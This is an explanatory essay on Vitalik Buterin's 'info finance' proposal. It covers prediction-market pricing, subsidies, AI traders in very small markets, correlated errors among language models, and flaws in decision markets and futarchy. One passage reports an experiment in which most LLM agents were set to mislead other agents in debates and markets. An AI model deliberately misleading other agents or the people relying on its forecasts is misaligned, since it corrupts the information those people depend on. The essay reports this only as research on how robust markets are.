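# Vitalik Buterin's "From prediction markets to info finance" and its case for AI traders

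## What is info finance, and why did Buterin propose it?

Info finance means designing markets to extract a chosen piece of information. The term comes from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of Ethereum, a blockchain (a ledger that many independent computers maintain together so that no single company controls it). His 2024 essay *From prediction markets to info finance* argues that betting on elections is only the first use of a much broader method. Buterin expected AI programs to do much of the trading and hoped the resulting prices would help with journalism, science, social media and the governance of organizations.

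### How a bet becomes a probability

The familiar example is the prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a certain candidate wins an election and nothing otherwise, and it trades at 60 cents. A trader who thinks the candidate has a 70% chance of winning expects the contract to pay 70 cents on average, a gain of 10 cents. A trader who thinks the chance is 50% can expect a similar gain by paying about 40 cents for the opposite contract, which pays $1 if the candidate loses. The first trader's purchases push the price of the original contract up, and the second trader's push it down. People read the price at which these pressures balance as a probability, so a price of 60 cents means a 60% chance that the candidate wins.

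That reading is only approximate. Corvinak's *Polymarket* (2026) points out that prices also reflect trading costs, appetite for risk and how easy it is to find someone to trade with, and that a single rich trader can move a price further than many small ones. A trader who thinks the true figure is 62% may not bother to correct a price of 60 cents if fees would use up the expected 2-cent profit.

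Before fees, traders can only win what other traders lose. A well-informed trader therefore needs someone to bet against, and may not find anyone on a dull question. A sponsor who wants the answer can provide a subsidy, which is money the sponsor is prepared to lose to traders in exchange for the information in the price. Suppose the sponsor offers 50 contracts at 60 cents, each paying $1 if an event happens, and a trader's research gives good reason to put the probability at 80%. The trader pays $30 for contracts worth $40 on average. The sponsor loses $10 on average but learns that someone with money at stake thinks 60% is too low. An automated market maker, a program that quotes a price and trades with anyone, can make such offers around the clock and adjust the price after each trade. In a 2026 thread that MyToken summarized, Buterin called these sponsors "info buyers".

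### Buterin's stake in the subject

Buterin created Ethereum at 19, according to Fortune (2023), and took up prediction markets soon afterwards. Ethereum can run programs that hold and pay out money, so it suits both betting markets and decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), which are groups that govern shared funds or software through rules on a blockchain. Buterin (2014), in *An Introduction to Futarchy*, welcomed DAOs as a place to try out new forms of governance quickly. The form he had in mind was futarchy, the economist Robin Hanson's proposal that people vote on goals and use markets to choose the policies.

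Buterin has also bet on prediction markets himself. He writes in the info finance essay that he was using Augur, an early prediction market on Ethereum, by 2015, and that he made $58,000 betting on the 2020 American election. He remained enthusiastic through a long period in which little came of the idea. In a January 2024 essay, quoted by the blog Astral Codex Ten, he called prediction markets "a holy grail of epistemics technology" (epistemics means finding out what is true) but conceded that they had not taken off much in practice.

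Polymarket, a platform where people bet in cryptocurrency on public events, became a regular reference during the 2024 presidential campaign. CheckSig's *Polymarket* (2026) lists Buterin among the company's investors that year. The essay's main example is therefore a product in which its author has a financial interest. That doesn't refute anything in the essay, but it is a reason to examine the examples closely.

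### A betting site and a news site

The essay describes Polymarket as a betting site for participants and "a news site for everyone else," a line that Marginal Revolution's *Info Finance has a Future!* (2024) quotes. Someone who never bets can still read the price chart as they would a headline.

Buterin's first example is the American election of November 2024. Before the vote, Donald Trump had about a 60% chance of winning on Polymarket, while other sources had the race even. Buterin rightly didn't make much of this, because Trump's win was only 1.2 times as probable under the first forecast as under the second, which makes it weak evidence for either. He cared more about how quickly and bluntly Polymarket showed the likely result on election night. At 3:40 a.m. Eastern time, while many commentators were in his view still encouraging viewers to hope for good news for Kamala Harris, Polymarket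 put Trump's chances above 95% and the chances of Republicans taking every branch of government above 90%.

His second example, which he preferred, is odder because the event traders were betting on did not happen. In July 2024 Venezuelans protested against a presidential election that Nicolás Maduro's government had rigged. Buterin had seen many such stories and assumed the protests would fail. Then he saw that Polymarket traders had staked over $100,000 on whether Maduro would fall, at a price implying a 23% chance. That was high enough to make him read further, and he learned that the protests were massive and that the opposition had documented the fraud unusually well. Maduro stayed in power, but Buterin had still learned from the price that this story deserved more attention than earlier ones like it.

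One outcome can't settle whether 23% was a good estimate, and Buterin's own trading record suggests that such prices may be biased. According to DL News' *How Vitalik Buterin made $70,000 on Polymarket*, he made that profit, apparently in 2025, by looking for markets in "crazy mode" and betting that "crazy things won't happen". If the strategy works reliably, dramatic events trade too high, and readers should assume their true probabilities are somewhat lower. The Venezuelan example supports using prices to notice that something may be happening, but not treating them as accurate probabilities.

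Buterin warns against trusting the charts completely. If everyone believed them, anyone with money could push a price to a chosen level and no one would dare to bet against it. A price is informative only because some traders think it is wrong and trade on that belief. News outlets also mislead, because they earn clicks by exaggerating, so he advises using prices and news to check each other. A reader has reason to doubt an alarming article if the price of the related event has not moved, and can read the news to find out why a price has jumped for no apparent reason. He apparently does this himself. Yellow's *Vitalik Buterin says prediction markets beat social media for truth seeking* quotes him on reading a frightening headline, "then checking polymarket prices and feeling calmer."

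A later example from Venezuela is less comfortable. American forces captured Maduro on 3 January 2026, and Rogelberg (2026), in *One Polymarket user made more than $400,000 in profits*, reported on a trader who had bet on his removal within 24 hours of the operation. Columbia Journalism Review's *Are prediction markets actually good for journalism* describes the ensuing speculation that people were betting on attacks they knew about in advance. An insider's bet may well make prices more accurate for people who only read them, but the traders on the other side lose money, and they have less reason to take part if they expect more of the same.

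### Starting from the question

The argument so far defends prediction markets as they exist. Info finance generalizes them, and the essay defines it in two steps, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution reproduced in *Info Finance*: "start from a fact that you want to know", and then "deliberately design a market to optimally elicit that information from market participants."

Buterin acknowledges that all finance already involves information, since share and bond prices reflect what investors expect. Info finance differs, he argues, because it starts with a question and then designs a market to answer it. Someone who wants to know whether a government will fall could watch the price of its bonds, but that price also moves with interest rates, the country's exports and the mood of lenders, so the observer has to guess how much of each movement concerns the government's survival. A contract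 that pays $1 if the government falls by a certain date removes most of the guessing. Buterin compares this with "correct-by-construction" software, which engineers design so that its correctness follows from how they build it, instead of writing it first and looking for faults afterwards.

The essay also distinguishes bettors, who make predictions, from readers, who use them. The market price is a public good because anyone can look at it, and doing so leaves no less for others. Since readers don't pay, the money that attracts good traders has to come from less-informed traders or from a sponsor's subsidy.

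Buterin's clearest illustration of what the design step adds is a failure. Projects such as BitClout (now DeSo) and friend.tech created a tradable token for each of many individuals, so that buyers could speculate on a person's rising reputation. These projects did set out to create a price for something people might want to know, so Buterin counts them as a raw form of info finance. But nobody can say what a token's price of $5 means. An election contract ends on a known date at $0 or $1, and a trader who paid 90 cents for the losing side is out 90 cents. A personal token of this kind has no such day of reckoning. Its holder does well if later buyers pay more, so a rising price is itself a reason to buy, and the price can climb a long way without anyone learning anything about the person. (Buterin's word for this feedback is reflexivity. Yellow reports him arguing that keeping prices between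 zero and one dampens it.)

Buterin thinks better versions are possible if designers consider where a token's ultimate value comes from, and he mentions Hanson's reputation futures as one possible end point. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a young researcher's method is in use at ten other laboratories within five years. Its price would give a funder a specific forecast. The contract would also be much duller to trade, which may be part of why the vague version came first.

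Other designs in the essay differ more from election betting. In decision markets, traders predict how a chosen measure would turn out under each of several possible decisions. In another scheme, traders predict the verdicts of a trusted but expensive human process, which then needs to run on only a few of the questions. Buterin had DAOs particularly in mind here. Their members face more votes than they care to follow, so they either delegate, which concentrates power, or don't vote, which leaves the organization open to attack.

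### Why this decade

None of the underlying theory was new in 2024. Buterin admits that people had been writing about prediction and decision markets for decades, so he needs to explain why an old idea that had mostly disappointed should now succeed.

Buterin first argues that there is demand for info finance because people do not know whom to trust on politics, science or business and, worse, disagree about it. A market requires less trust than a newspaper does, because readers need only believe that traders dislike losing money, not that they are honest. Readers must still trust whoever rules on whether the event happened.

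Buterin also says that, until recently, blockchain fees were too high for these designs. A $2 fee hardly matters to someone betting thousands on a presidential race, but it would make a market unworkable if only $10 changes hands. His last reason is AI, which could supply traders for questions too minor to be worth a person's time. The broader proposal depends most on this reason. Lower fees and a distrustful public might lead to more election markets, but Buterin imagines millions of tiny markets, which people were never going to trade in themselves.

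### The place of info finance in d/acc

The 2024 essay presents all this as a good use of markets and of Ethereum. Buterin's other writings fit it into a larger programme that he calls d/acc. He set it out in *My techno-optimism* (2023), partly in response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen calling for faster technological progress. Buterin shared much of Andreessen's enthusiasm but argued that direction matters as well as speed, and that pursuing profit will not by itself lead technology in the right direction. The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" for defence, decentralization, democracy or differential. "Differential" means that society should speed up some technologies more than others. Buterin favours those that make it easier for people to protect themselves without handing power to a central protector. His model is Switzerland, where mountains helped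 a country with a weak central government survive by making invasion difficult.

He applies the idea to disease, physical infrastructure and computer security, and also to what he calls info-defense. Info-defense differs from computer security in whether reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is. They can when a thief empties someone's cryptocurrency wallet, but often can't when a post is misleading, and creating an authority with the power to settle the matter would be dangerous. Buterin wants tools that let a large group work it out. One is Community Notes, the system on the social network X that attaches corrections to posts. According to its engineer Baxter (2024), in *Community Notes*, a note appears only if users who typically disagree with each other both like it. Another is the prediction market. Buterin's example at the time was a Polymarket contract on Sam Altman, whom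 OpenAI's board had just tried to remove. The contract helped people judge how much each hour's revelations mattered. He complained even then that such markets attract little trading except on famous events, and suggested having AIs trade in them, an idea he developed in the later essay.

In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Buterin argues against relying on a central judge because the centre is often itself the source of risk. He cites the World Health Organization's refusal for years to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air. In a scenario similar to the Venezuelan example, he imagines a citizen in 2042 who has learned to dismiss reports of new epidemics, until a prediction market shows a 60% chance of at least 10,000 cases. Near the end of the essay, he names info finance and a funding scheme called Deep Funding as ways for AI to serve as one component of governance.

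The two projects also overlapped at Devcon, Ethereum's developer conference, where Buterin and others held a d/acc day five days after the info-finance essay appeared. The programme for *d/acc Discovery Day* lists "Public Epistemics and Social Technologies" among its themes and includes speakers from Polymarket and Community Notes. Hanson spoke on the *Prediction market panel* (2024) and joined Buterin for the *d/acc closing panel* (2024).

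The physicist Michael Nielsen raised two doubts about d/acc in general that bear on how well prediction markets fit the programme. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, Nielsen (2023) argued that most technologies serve attackers as well as defenders, and that markets tend to undersupply safety because it is a public good, a problem for which Buterin had offered no specific remedy. Subsidized markets partly answer the second doubt, at least where the public good is information, but they leave open who will pay the subsidy.

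Markets also raise a problem about democracy, because they weight opinions by money, whereas Community Notes counts people. Buterin recognizes this problem in *My techno-optimism*, where he criticizes Carbonvote, an early Ethereum poll that weighted opinions by holdings of the currency, because a few wealthy holders dominated it. A defender of markets can reply that a rich voter loses no money for being wrong, while a rich trader who pushes a price away from the truth lets others profit by pushing it back. I think that reply is sound, but it depends on someone being there to make the correcting trade. Thousands of people look for such trades during a presidential election, but there may be no one looking when a DAO has to settle a routine question.

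## Can AI traders make very small markets informative?

Prediction markets price routine questions poorly because researching the answer costs more than a trader can earn from it. Suppose a DAO wants to know whether a $5,000 grant will produce working software by June, and traders have staked a total of $200 on the question. A trader could spend an afternoon reading the applicant's earlier code and talking to former colleagues. They would earn less than $200 even if they won every dollar in the market, and they would typically win only a small fraction of that.

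The researcher would also struggle to find anyone to bet against, since hardly anyone bets on a software grant for fun. If only well-informed people trade, an offer to bet suggests that the other side knows something, so the sensible response is to decline. Economists call the formal version of this argument the no-trade theorem. Buterin acknowledges the problem in the part of the info-finance essay that Marginal Revolution reproduces, where he writes that many people think only the largest and most sensational markets can work without subsidies.

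### From $50 to $10

Buterin proposes having software do the research, an idea he argued for at length in his January 2024 essay on combining cryptocurrency with AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 2/19/24* (2024) quotes him as saying that prediction markets had disappointed until then because the biggest participants were often irrational and people with the right knowledge wouldn't bother to bet unless a lot of money was involved. Optimists hoped better websites would fix this, but Buterin replied that earlier attempts had failed to reach the necessary scale, so something new had to change. He suggested AI traders on every question.

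Marginal Revolution's *Vitalik on AI and crypto* (2024) quotes Buterin as saying that an AI will work for less than $1 an hour. If a sponsor offers a $50 subsidy, he expects people to ignore it, but "thousands of AIs will easily swarm all over the question." The reward for any one answer may be tiny, but the reward for building an AI that predicts well in general could run to millions. By November he was using a smaller example, a market with $10 of volume.

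Someone also has to rule on the outcome, and paying a person to spend twenty minutes checking whether the software works could easily cost more than the subsidy. Buterin therefore suggested that AIs settle most disputes too. Humans would rule only after a series of appeals in which both sides had committed large amounts of money.

### What a $10 subsidy pays for

A specific automated market maker makes these figures easier to judge. The standard design is Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule. The program counts the "yes" contracts it has sold (*y*) and the "no" contracts it has sold (*n*), each of which pays $1 if correct, and calculates

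*C* = *b* × ln(e^(*y*/*b*) + e^(*n*/*b*)).

A trader pays the amount that the purchase adds to *C*. The sponsor chooses *b*, and traders must spend more to move the price when *b* is larger.

Before anyone trades, both counts are zero, the price is 50 cents and *C* equals *b* ln 2. The sponsor does worst if traders buy "yes" until the price is almost $1 and the event then happens. The program owes *y* dollars and has collected only slightly more than *y* − *b* ln 2, so the loss can't exceed *b* ln 2. A sponsor willing to lose at most $10 sets *b* to 10/ln 2, or about 14.43.

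Suppose a trader finds good evidence that the true chance is 80%. Moving the price from 50 to 80 cents takes 20 "yes" contracts, which cost $13.22 in total because the price rises as the trader buys. They are worth $16 on average, so the trader expects to make $2.78, and the sponsor expects to lose the same amount. Smaller corrections earn much less, so the subsidy mostly pays for a rough answer. A trader who rightly moves the price from 50% to 60% expects to make 29 cents, and one who rightly moves it from 80% to 85% expects to make 12 cents.

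Nobody will do an hour's research for $2.78, but an AI run that costs 10 cents would leave a profit of $2.68. Across a million such markets, the profit would be about $2.7 million, which illustrates Buterin's point about the value of a generally good forecaster.

Ten cents may not buy a good forecast, however. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, July 2026), Scott Alexander asked a commercial system from FutureSearch whether Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. The system took five minutes, cited 212 sources and answered 7%, close to the 5–10% that a top human forecaster gave. It cost him $8. That was a retail price, and a cheaper run might do nearly as well on a simple question. But a trader who paid $8 for research would lose money in the $10 market, and a sponsor would have to risk about $29 for the same correction just to cover the research.

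Competition makes the problem worse. If 100 agents each spend 10 cents on research, they spend $10 in total competing for $2.78. If they all conclude that the chance is 80% and each is equally likely to trade first, each can expect less than 3 cents back. Sensible owners would withdraw their agents until about 27 were left, and duplicated research would still use up almost all the profit. Buterin's swarm has the same problem at $50, where the same correction is worth $13.90 and 1,000 agents would spend $100 on research. Because most of the money goes to whoever trades first, each agent also has a reason to do only brief research before betting.

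### What people trade when nobody chooses the questions

Polymarket and its main rival, Kalshi, depend on human bettors, who trade mostly on a few subjects. Dan Schwarz, who built Google's current internal prediction market and now runs FutureSearch, wrote in the magazine Asterisk (2026) that sports made up roughly 90% of the money traded on Kalshi. On Polymarket, sports, cryptocurrency prices and elections made up over 80%. (Shares vary by month and method. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* put sports at 81% of Kalshi and 37% of Polymarket in January 2026.) After Schwarz removed the categories he thought useless and sorted the rest, 6,797 potentially useful markets remained out of about 194,000.

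When Kalshi opened in 2021, it tried the kind of market that experts had asked for, with weekly questions on Covid cases and vaccinations. These markets averaged $8,000 each, which Schwarz considers too little to be credible, and some were badly wrong. One gave a 3% chance that Germany would exceed 35,000 cases in a late-December week. The Omicron variant hit a week later, and cases did exceed that number. Schwarz found no sign that any hospital system or public health body had adopted the forecasts.

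Schwarz also checked whether markets with heavier trading were more accurate. They were among markets that lasted 90 days or more, which made up about a quarter of his sample. He found no statistically significant relationship in shorter ones. That is mildly encouraging for small markets, since it suggests that short-term prices can be accurate without a large volume of bets. But Schwarz's useful markets typically attract tens of thousands of dollars, so his data can't show what would happen at $10. The Covid markets also don't test Buterin's idea, because capable AI traders did not exist in 2021.

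Schwarz's most damaging observation for info finance is that a story must already be big before it draws enough bettors to produce a useful price. He therefore sees these platforms monitoring known risks but not detecting new ones. Buterin's Venezuelan example fits that description, since the protests were already international news. To detect a risk early, a sponsor would have to ask about it before it attracted much interest, and traders would have to respond.

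### AI agents with real money

*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu et al., 2026) gave six leading models $10,000 each and let them trade on Kalshi for 57 days early in 2026. The models could search the web, keep notes and trade every 15 to 45 minutes on a fixed list of 29 kinds of market. All six lost between 16% and 31% of their money, and models that did more research did no better. Trading costs probably caused some of the losses, because a contract bought for 50 cents may sell for only 48 a moment later, and one model traded 886 times. On Polymarket, where the models could search for their own markets, they lost an average of only about 1% over a month, although that average includes a model that never placed a bet.

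Specialized systems seem to have done much better. The founder of Preseen, an AI forecasting company, told Alexander that its system had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. He did not expect to repeat this, because his AI had already taken most of the easy money and similar AIs were now competing for the rest.

The owner of a hobby agent on Manifold, a play-money prediction site, estimated that it used about $10 of computing a week and won play money nominally worth roughly the same amount. It did some of its best trading on obscure questions, as Buterin would hope. But the owner had to write many rules to stop it from trading badly, and this is an anecdote about one agent.

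Results like these are an imperfect guide to a $10 market. On Kalshi, an AI has to beat a price that professionals have already corrected, whereas in a subsidized market that opens at 50%, it only has to beat an arbitrary starting point. Some questions on ForecastBench, a forecasting test, include the current market price. Dominus (2026) calculated in August that none of the 527 forecasters on its leaderboard had reliably beaten that price, and 442 had done worse. An AI does well to copy a good price where one exists, but a DAO's routine question has none, so the AI should be compared with the people the DAO might otherwise consult.

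On that comparison, AI has almost caught up with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, announced in July that the gap had probably closed (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores came from a single exercise in 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest here, but the complaint is fair.

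A newer comparison avoids this problem. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on Metaculus, a forecasting site without betting. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a margin well within what chance could produce; a year earlier they had won by 20. Four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual bot. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that bots held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus tournament that August. De Neufville works with Preseen, but in 2025 he had written that language models could not compete with the best humans.

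### A crowd that makes the same mistakes

Good individual forecasts do not guarantee a good market, because a crowd is wiser than its members only if they make different mistakes. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, using Hanson's market maker. Ten copies of a small open model took turns trading on trivia questions, each with one right and one wrong answer. The market was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single copy answering alone. Raising the number of traders to 40 made no real difference.

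A formula from statistics explains this. If *ρ* is the correlation between two agents' errors (0 if the errors are unrelated, 1 if the agents always fail together), then *N* agents are about as informative as *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. Begin and colleagues measured a correlation of about 0.7, so ten agents are about as informative as 1.4 independent ones. Even a million could not exceed 1/0.7, or 1.43. Agents from different model families had a correlation of 0.4, which raises the figure for ten agents to about 2.2. Part of the correlation came from the stage of training that teaches a model to give answers people prefer, which raised it from 0.56 to 0.80 in one model.

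These were small models, the questions were about popular misconceptions, and the agents bet too confidently. But larger models have the same problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and put the average correlation of their errors at 0.77, against 0.1 to 0.3 for people. By the same formula, the three models count as about 1.2 independent forecasters, while ten people with a correlation of 0.2 count as 3.6. Better models may not fix this. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), more accurate models make fewer errors but share more of them, even when different companies built them.

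Choosing the models carefully helps. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, looked for the best way to divide five forecasts per question among models, using 113 questions about real events. The best combination used four different models. Grok 4 was only third best on its own, but leaving it out worsened the results most because its forecasts differed more from the others'.

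A market rewards this kind of difference. Once one copy has moved the price to 80%, an identical copy has nothing to gain by trading, while an agent that knows something new can still profit. But that profit may be only the 12 cents calculated above, which barely covers a 10-cent run and not an $8 one. Shared errors also weaken Buterin's plan for cheap settlement. If three AI judges are each right 82% of the time and err independently, a majority vote would be right about 91% of the time. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) reports that real models fell short of this, typically because the evidence they found was ambiguous or misleading for all of them.

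### Why not just ask the AIs?

If AI forecasters are this good, a sponsor could skip the market, ask three different models and take the median. At 10 cents per model, this would cost 30 cents, compared with an expected $2.78 for the subsidy in the example, and it would still avoid putting one AI in charge. Alexander adds that traders, unlike an AI that simply answers, have a motive to exploit a badly worded question. Schwarz predicts in Asterisk that people will ask Claude, Anthropic's model, even where markets are more accurate, because it can explain its answers and respond to follow-up questions.

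Defenders of markets can reply that a customer has no easy way to know which AI to trust. In 2024 Astral Codex Ten described a hypothetical "search engine for the future" that would address this. The customer would pay a small fee to subsidize a market, several competing bots would bet within seconds, and an AI moderator would settle the question later. Bots that were often wrong would lose their money, so the customer wouldn't have to evaluate them. Choosing forecasters well does matter, since in the Metaculus comparison a team of all 274 bots scored about 12 points per question below the professionals, while the ten best nearly tied with them. But Metaculus learned this by scoring forecasts, without any betting. A sponsor could do the same and pay the best performers directly.

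A scoreboard lacks protection against participants who want to mislead. Begin and colleagues compared their market with a debate in which the agents exchanged arguments. When nine of the ten agents were honest, debate was right 74.0% of the time and the market 67.6%. When nine were trying to mislead, debate fell to 44.0%, worse than a coin toss, and the market to 59.6%. An open market might therefore be worth its extra cost when anyone can take part and some participants want to distort the answer. A sponsor who picks three models has less need for that protection.

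A stronger argument for markets is that they can draw out private information, but this works best in large markets. Three AIs that read the same websites will not learn what a grant applicant's former colleague knows, whereas a market lets that colleague make money by betting on it. In a $10 market, though, they could make only about $2.78. A personal AI agent with access to what the colleague knows and permission to bet might add this information cheaply, but nobody has shown this working. For a minor question that public sources can answer, asking a few different models looks cheaper and probably about as good.

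### Who should lose the money?

By February 2026 Buterin had become unhappy with who bears the losses in prediction markets. In a post on X, which MyToken summarizes, he distinguished three kinds of participants who lose money: naive traders, info buyers and hedgers.

Naive traders pay for most of today's activity. Capozzalo and Omelchenko (2026), in *Vitalik Calls Out Prediction Markets*, cite a finding that roughly 70% of Polymarket's traders lose money. Bartlett and O'Hara (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, found in 41.6 million Kalshi trades that people bet too much on "yes" in markets that mostly end in "no", and that their losses make up for what market makers lose to better-informed traders. Buterin objected that relying on such traders gives a platform a reason to "seek out traders with dumb opinions" and build a community that encourages them (quoted in Gizmodo's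 *Ethereum Creator Starting to Think This Whole Prediction Market Thing Might be Gambling*), though he saw nothing fundamentally immoral in taking money from people with foolish opinions. He thought platforms had given in to sports and short-term cryptocurrency bets because these bring in revenue when the crypto market is weak.

Buterin saw that when info buyers fund a market, its price is a public good, so each potential sponsor would rather someone else paid. AI makes the market cheaper to fund, but sponsors still have that incentive. The problem is serious for a question that matters to everyone, such as the chance of a pandemic. It is much less serious for a question about a DAO's own grant, because a $10 answer may be worth buying even if everyone else can read it for free.

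Buterin put most of his hope in hedgers, who accept a small expected loss in return for protection. His example was a biotech investor who would lose money if an election went a certain way. Suppose the investor's shares will be worth $90,000 if a particular candidate wins and $100,000 otherwise, and the candidate has a 50% chance of winning. The investor spends $5,100 on 10,000 contracts at 51 cents each, which pay $1 each if the candidate wins. The investor then ends up with $94,900 whoever wins, $100 less than the $95,000 average without the contracts. The investor can be happy to make that trade year after year, which is why Buterin considers hedging more sustainable than gambling.

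He then extended the idea to everyday expenses, with markets on the prices of major categories of goods and services in each region. An AI running on a person's own device would study their spending and assemble a basket of contracts covering a chosen number of days of expected costs. People could then keep their savings in shares or cryptocurrency and use these baskets for stability, and would no longer need cryptocurrencies pegged to the dollar. One obstacle is that money tied up in a contract usually earns nothing. The Block's *Polymarket investor Vitalik Buterin says prediction markets need to stop catering to 'dumb opinions'* (2026) notes that he had complained about this the previous August, and his solution was to denominate contracts in assets that earn a return. Another obstacle is that hedgers need markets deep enough to take large orders. van Haaster, in *Vitalik Buterin Warns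 Prediction Markets' Focus on Sports and Crypto Comes at a Cost*, points out that this is circular, because markets need hedgers to become deep.

Hedging does little for the millions of tiny markets in the 2024 essay, even if it is a better business than gambling. People want insurance against rent increases and election results, but almost nobody needs it against the failure of a $5,000 software grant. Hedgers also push prices slightly away from the true odds, as the investor did by paying 51 cents for a 50% chance. A DAO that wants to know about its grant would still have to pay for the answer itself, as an info buyer.

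## Can markets tell a group which decision is better?

A group choosing between two grants will see the outcome of only the one it picks. Decision markets are meant to predict both outcomes before it chooses. Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, traces them to an article he published in 1999. One of his standard examples, which *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* retells, is a company deciding whether to fire its chief executive. Traders bet on what the share price will be if the board fires the executive and if it doesn't, and the board compares the two predictions. Futarchy applies the same method to government, with voters choosing the measure of success.

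### Three markets and a division

Buterin's info-finance essay compares two decisions using three markets, in a passage that Marginal Revolution reproduces. Suppose a DAO must choose between A and B and judges success by a measure M, such as its income next year in thousands of dollars. In the first market, people bet on which option the DAO will choose. In the second, they trade a contract that pays M dollars if the DAO chooses A and nothing otherwise. In the third, they trade a contract that pays M dollars if the DAO chooses B and nothing otherwise.

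Suppose the first market gives A a 40% chance of being chosen, the M-if-A contract trades at $24, and the M-if-B contract trades at $33. The M-if-A contract has only a 40% chance of paying out, so its price implies that traders expect M to be about 24/0.4 = 60 if A is chosen. For B, they expect about 33/0.6 = 55. The prices therefore imply a higher M under A, even though B's contract costs more and the DAO will probably choose B.

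The first market also lets traders bet on M without betting on the decision. A trader who expects M to be 65 under A can sell 60 contracts that each pay $1 if the DAO chooses A, at 40 cents apiece, and use the $24 to buy one M-if-A contract. If the DAO chooses A and M is 65, the trader collects $65 and pays out $60. If the DAO chooses B, neither kind of contract pays anything, so the trader breaks even. Many designs get the same result more simply by refunding every bet on the option the DAO rejects.

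The division magnifies pricing errors for unlikely options. If A had only a 4% chance, its contract should trade at $2.40, and a price 20 cents too low would imply a value of 55 instead of 60, which erases A's lead.

### Good times and bad times

A more serious objection is that these prices reflect what tends to accompany a decision, which may differ from what the decision causes. Suppose good and bad times are equally likely, and M will be 80 in good times and 40 in bad times whatever the DAO does. A is an expansion and B is a set of cuts. The DAO's council will see the accounts before deciding, and the probability that it chooses A is 80% in good times and 20% in bad times.

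Overall, A has a 50% chance of being chosen. The M-if-A contract pays $80 with probability 0.4 and $40 with probability 0.1, so it is worth $36, and dividing by 0.5 gives an implied value of 72. The M-if-B contract is worth $24, which implies 48. A appears to be 24 points better, even though the choice makes no difference. The traders haven't made a mistake, because anyone who bet on the true causal figure of 60 for both options would lose money.

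The blogger Dynomight made this point in June 2025 in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, using an analogy from medicine. People with high vitamin D levels are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke. Randomized trials suggest that taking the vitamin helps a little at most. A version of the objection dates from 2015, according to *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*.

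Dynomight used an example with two coins to answer the objection that the council causes the trouble, and that a group bound to follow the prices would have no habits for traders to anticipate. Coin A has a 60% chance of heads on each flip. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads and a 41% chance of being one that always lands tails. Traders bet on heads for each coin, and the organizer flips whichever coin has the higher price and refunds bets on the other. A day before trading closes, the organizer reveals whether coin B always lands heads or always lands tails.

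A is the better coin, but before the reveal a contract on B is worth almost $1. If the reveal shows that B is the heads coin, its price goes to the top, the organizer flips it, and the contract pays. If B is the tails coin, its price collapses, the organizer doesn't flip it, and buyers get their money back. Bolton Bailey ran this as a real market, and traders bid B far above A, as Dynomight had predicted.

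In that version, the prices became correct before the decision. In Dynomight's second version, they may not, because the market is equally likely to close before or after the reveal. A B contract should then trade at about 74 cents, since it pays in 59% of cases and is refunded in 20.5% (0.59/0.795 is 0.74). Whenever the market closes early, the group flips B, the worse coin. This lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point, but by the same calculation, a B contract would trade at 62 cents, still above A, even if the coin had only a 45% chance of heads.

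Hanson accepted that both examples produce badly biased prices, but argued that they share an avoidable sequence in which traders set a price, then information arrives, then someone decides. He had discussed this bias since 1999 and had published two remedies in 2006, which were to allow trading by people with inside knowledge of the decision and to announce the timing of the decision just before making it. If the right moment to decide is uncertain, the group can hold a new market at each possible moment, with waiting as a third option.

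I think Hanson is right about the cause, and the DAO example supports him. If the council publishes its accounts before trading starts, everyone knows whether times are good, and both options are priced at 80 (or both at 40). His remedies are harder to apply when somebody profits from withholding information. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, a post from August 2026, describes a proposer who asks for $600,000 for a marketing campaign before anyone knows whether a major exchange will join it. The campaign is worth $1.2 million with the exchange and $100,000 without it, and the exchange has a 20% chance of joining, so the group loses $280,000 on average. But the proposal will probably pass mainly if the exchange joins, so traders price it as if the exchange is likely to join, which gives the proposer a strong reason to submit it early.

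### Rolling dice

Even without new information, refunds give traders a reason to lie. Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, describe a manager who will hire whichever of two developers the markets rate more likely to finish on time. The markets put developer A at 60% and B at 80%, but an expert believes the correct figures are 70% and 80%. Correcting A's price honestly earns the expert nothing, because the manager will still hire B and cancel A's market. The expert does better by raising A's price to 70% and pushing B's below that. The manager then hires A, and the expert is paid for correcting A's price and refunded for the false bet against B.

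Othman and Sandholm had already proved that no scoring rule prevents this if the manager always picks the favourite. Chen and colleagues extended the result by showing that traders have a reason to be honest in each trade only if every option has some chance of being chosen. The organizer therefore draws the decision at random with known probabilities and divides each payout by the probability of the option drawn. If the manager hires the favourite 95% of the time, bets on the other developer pay 20 times their original payout but count only one time in 20, so a trader's expected reward no longer depends on who gets the job.

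The same weighting corrects the example of good and bad times, provided the council draws its decision at random with the stated chances. In good times, when A has an 80% chance, the M-if-A contract pays 80/0.8 = $100. In bad times, it pays 40/0.2 = $200. The contract is worth 0.4 × $100 + 0.1 × $200 = $60, and the M-if-B contract is also worth $60, so the false gap of 24 points disappears.

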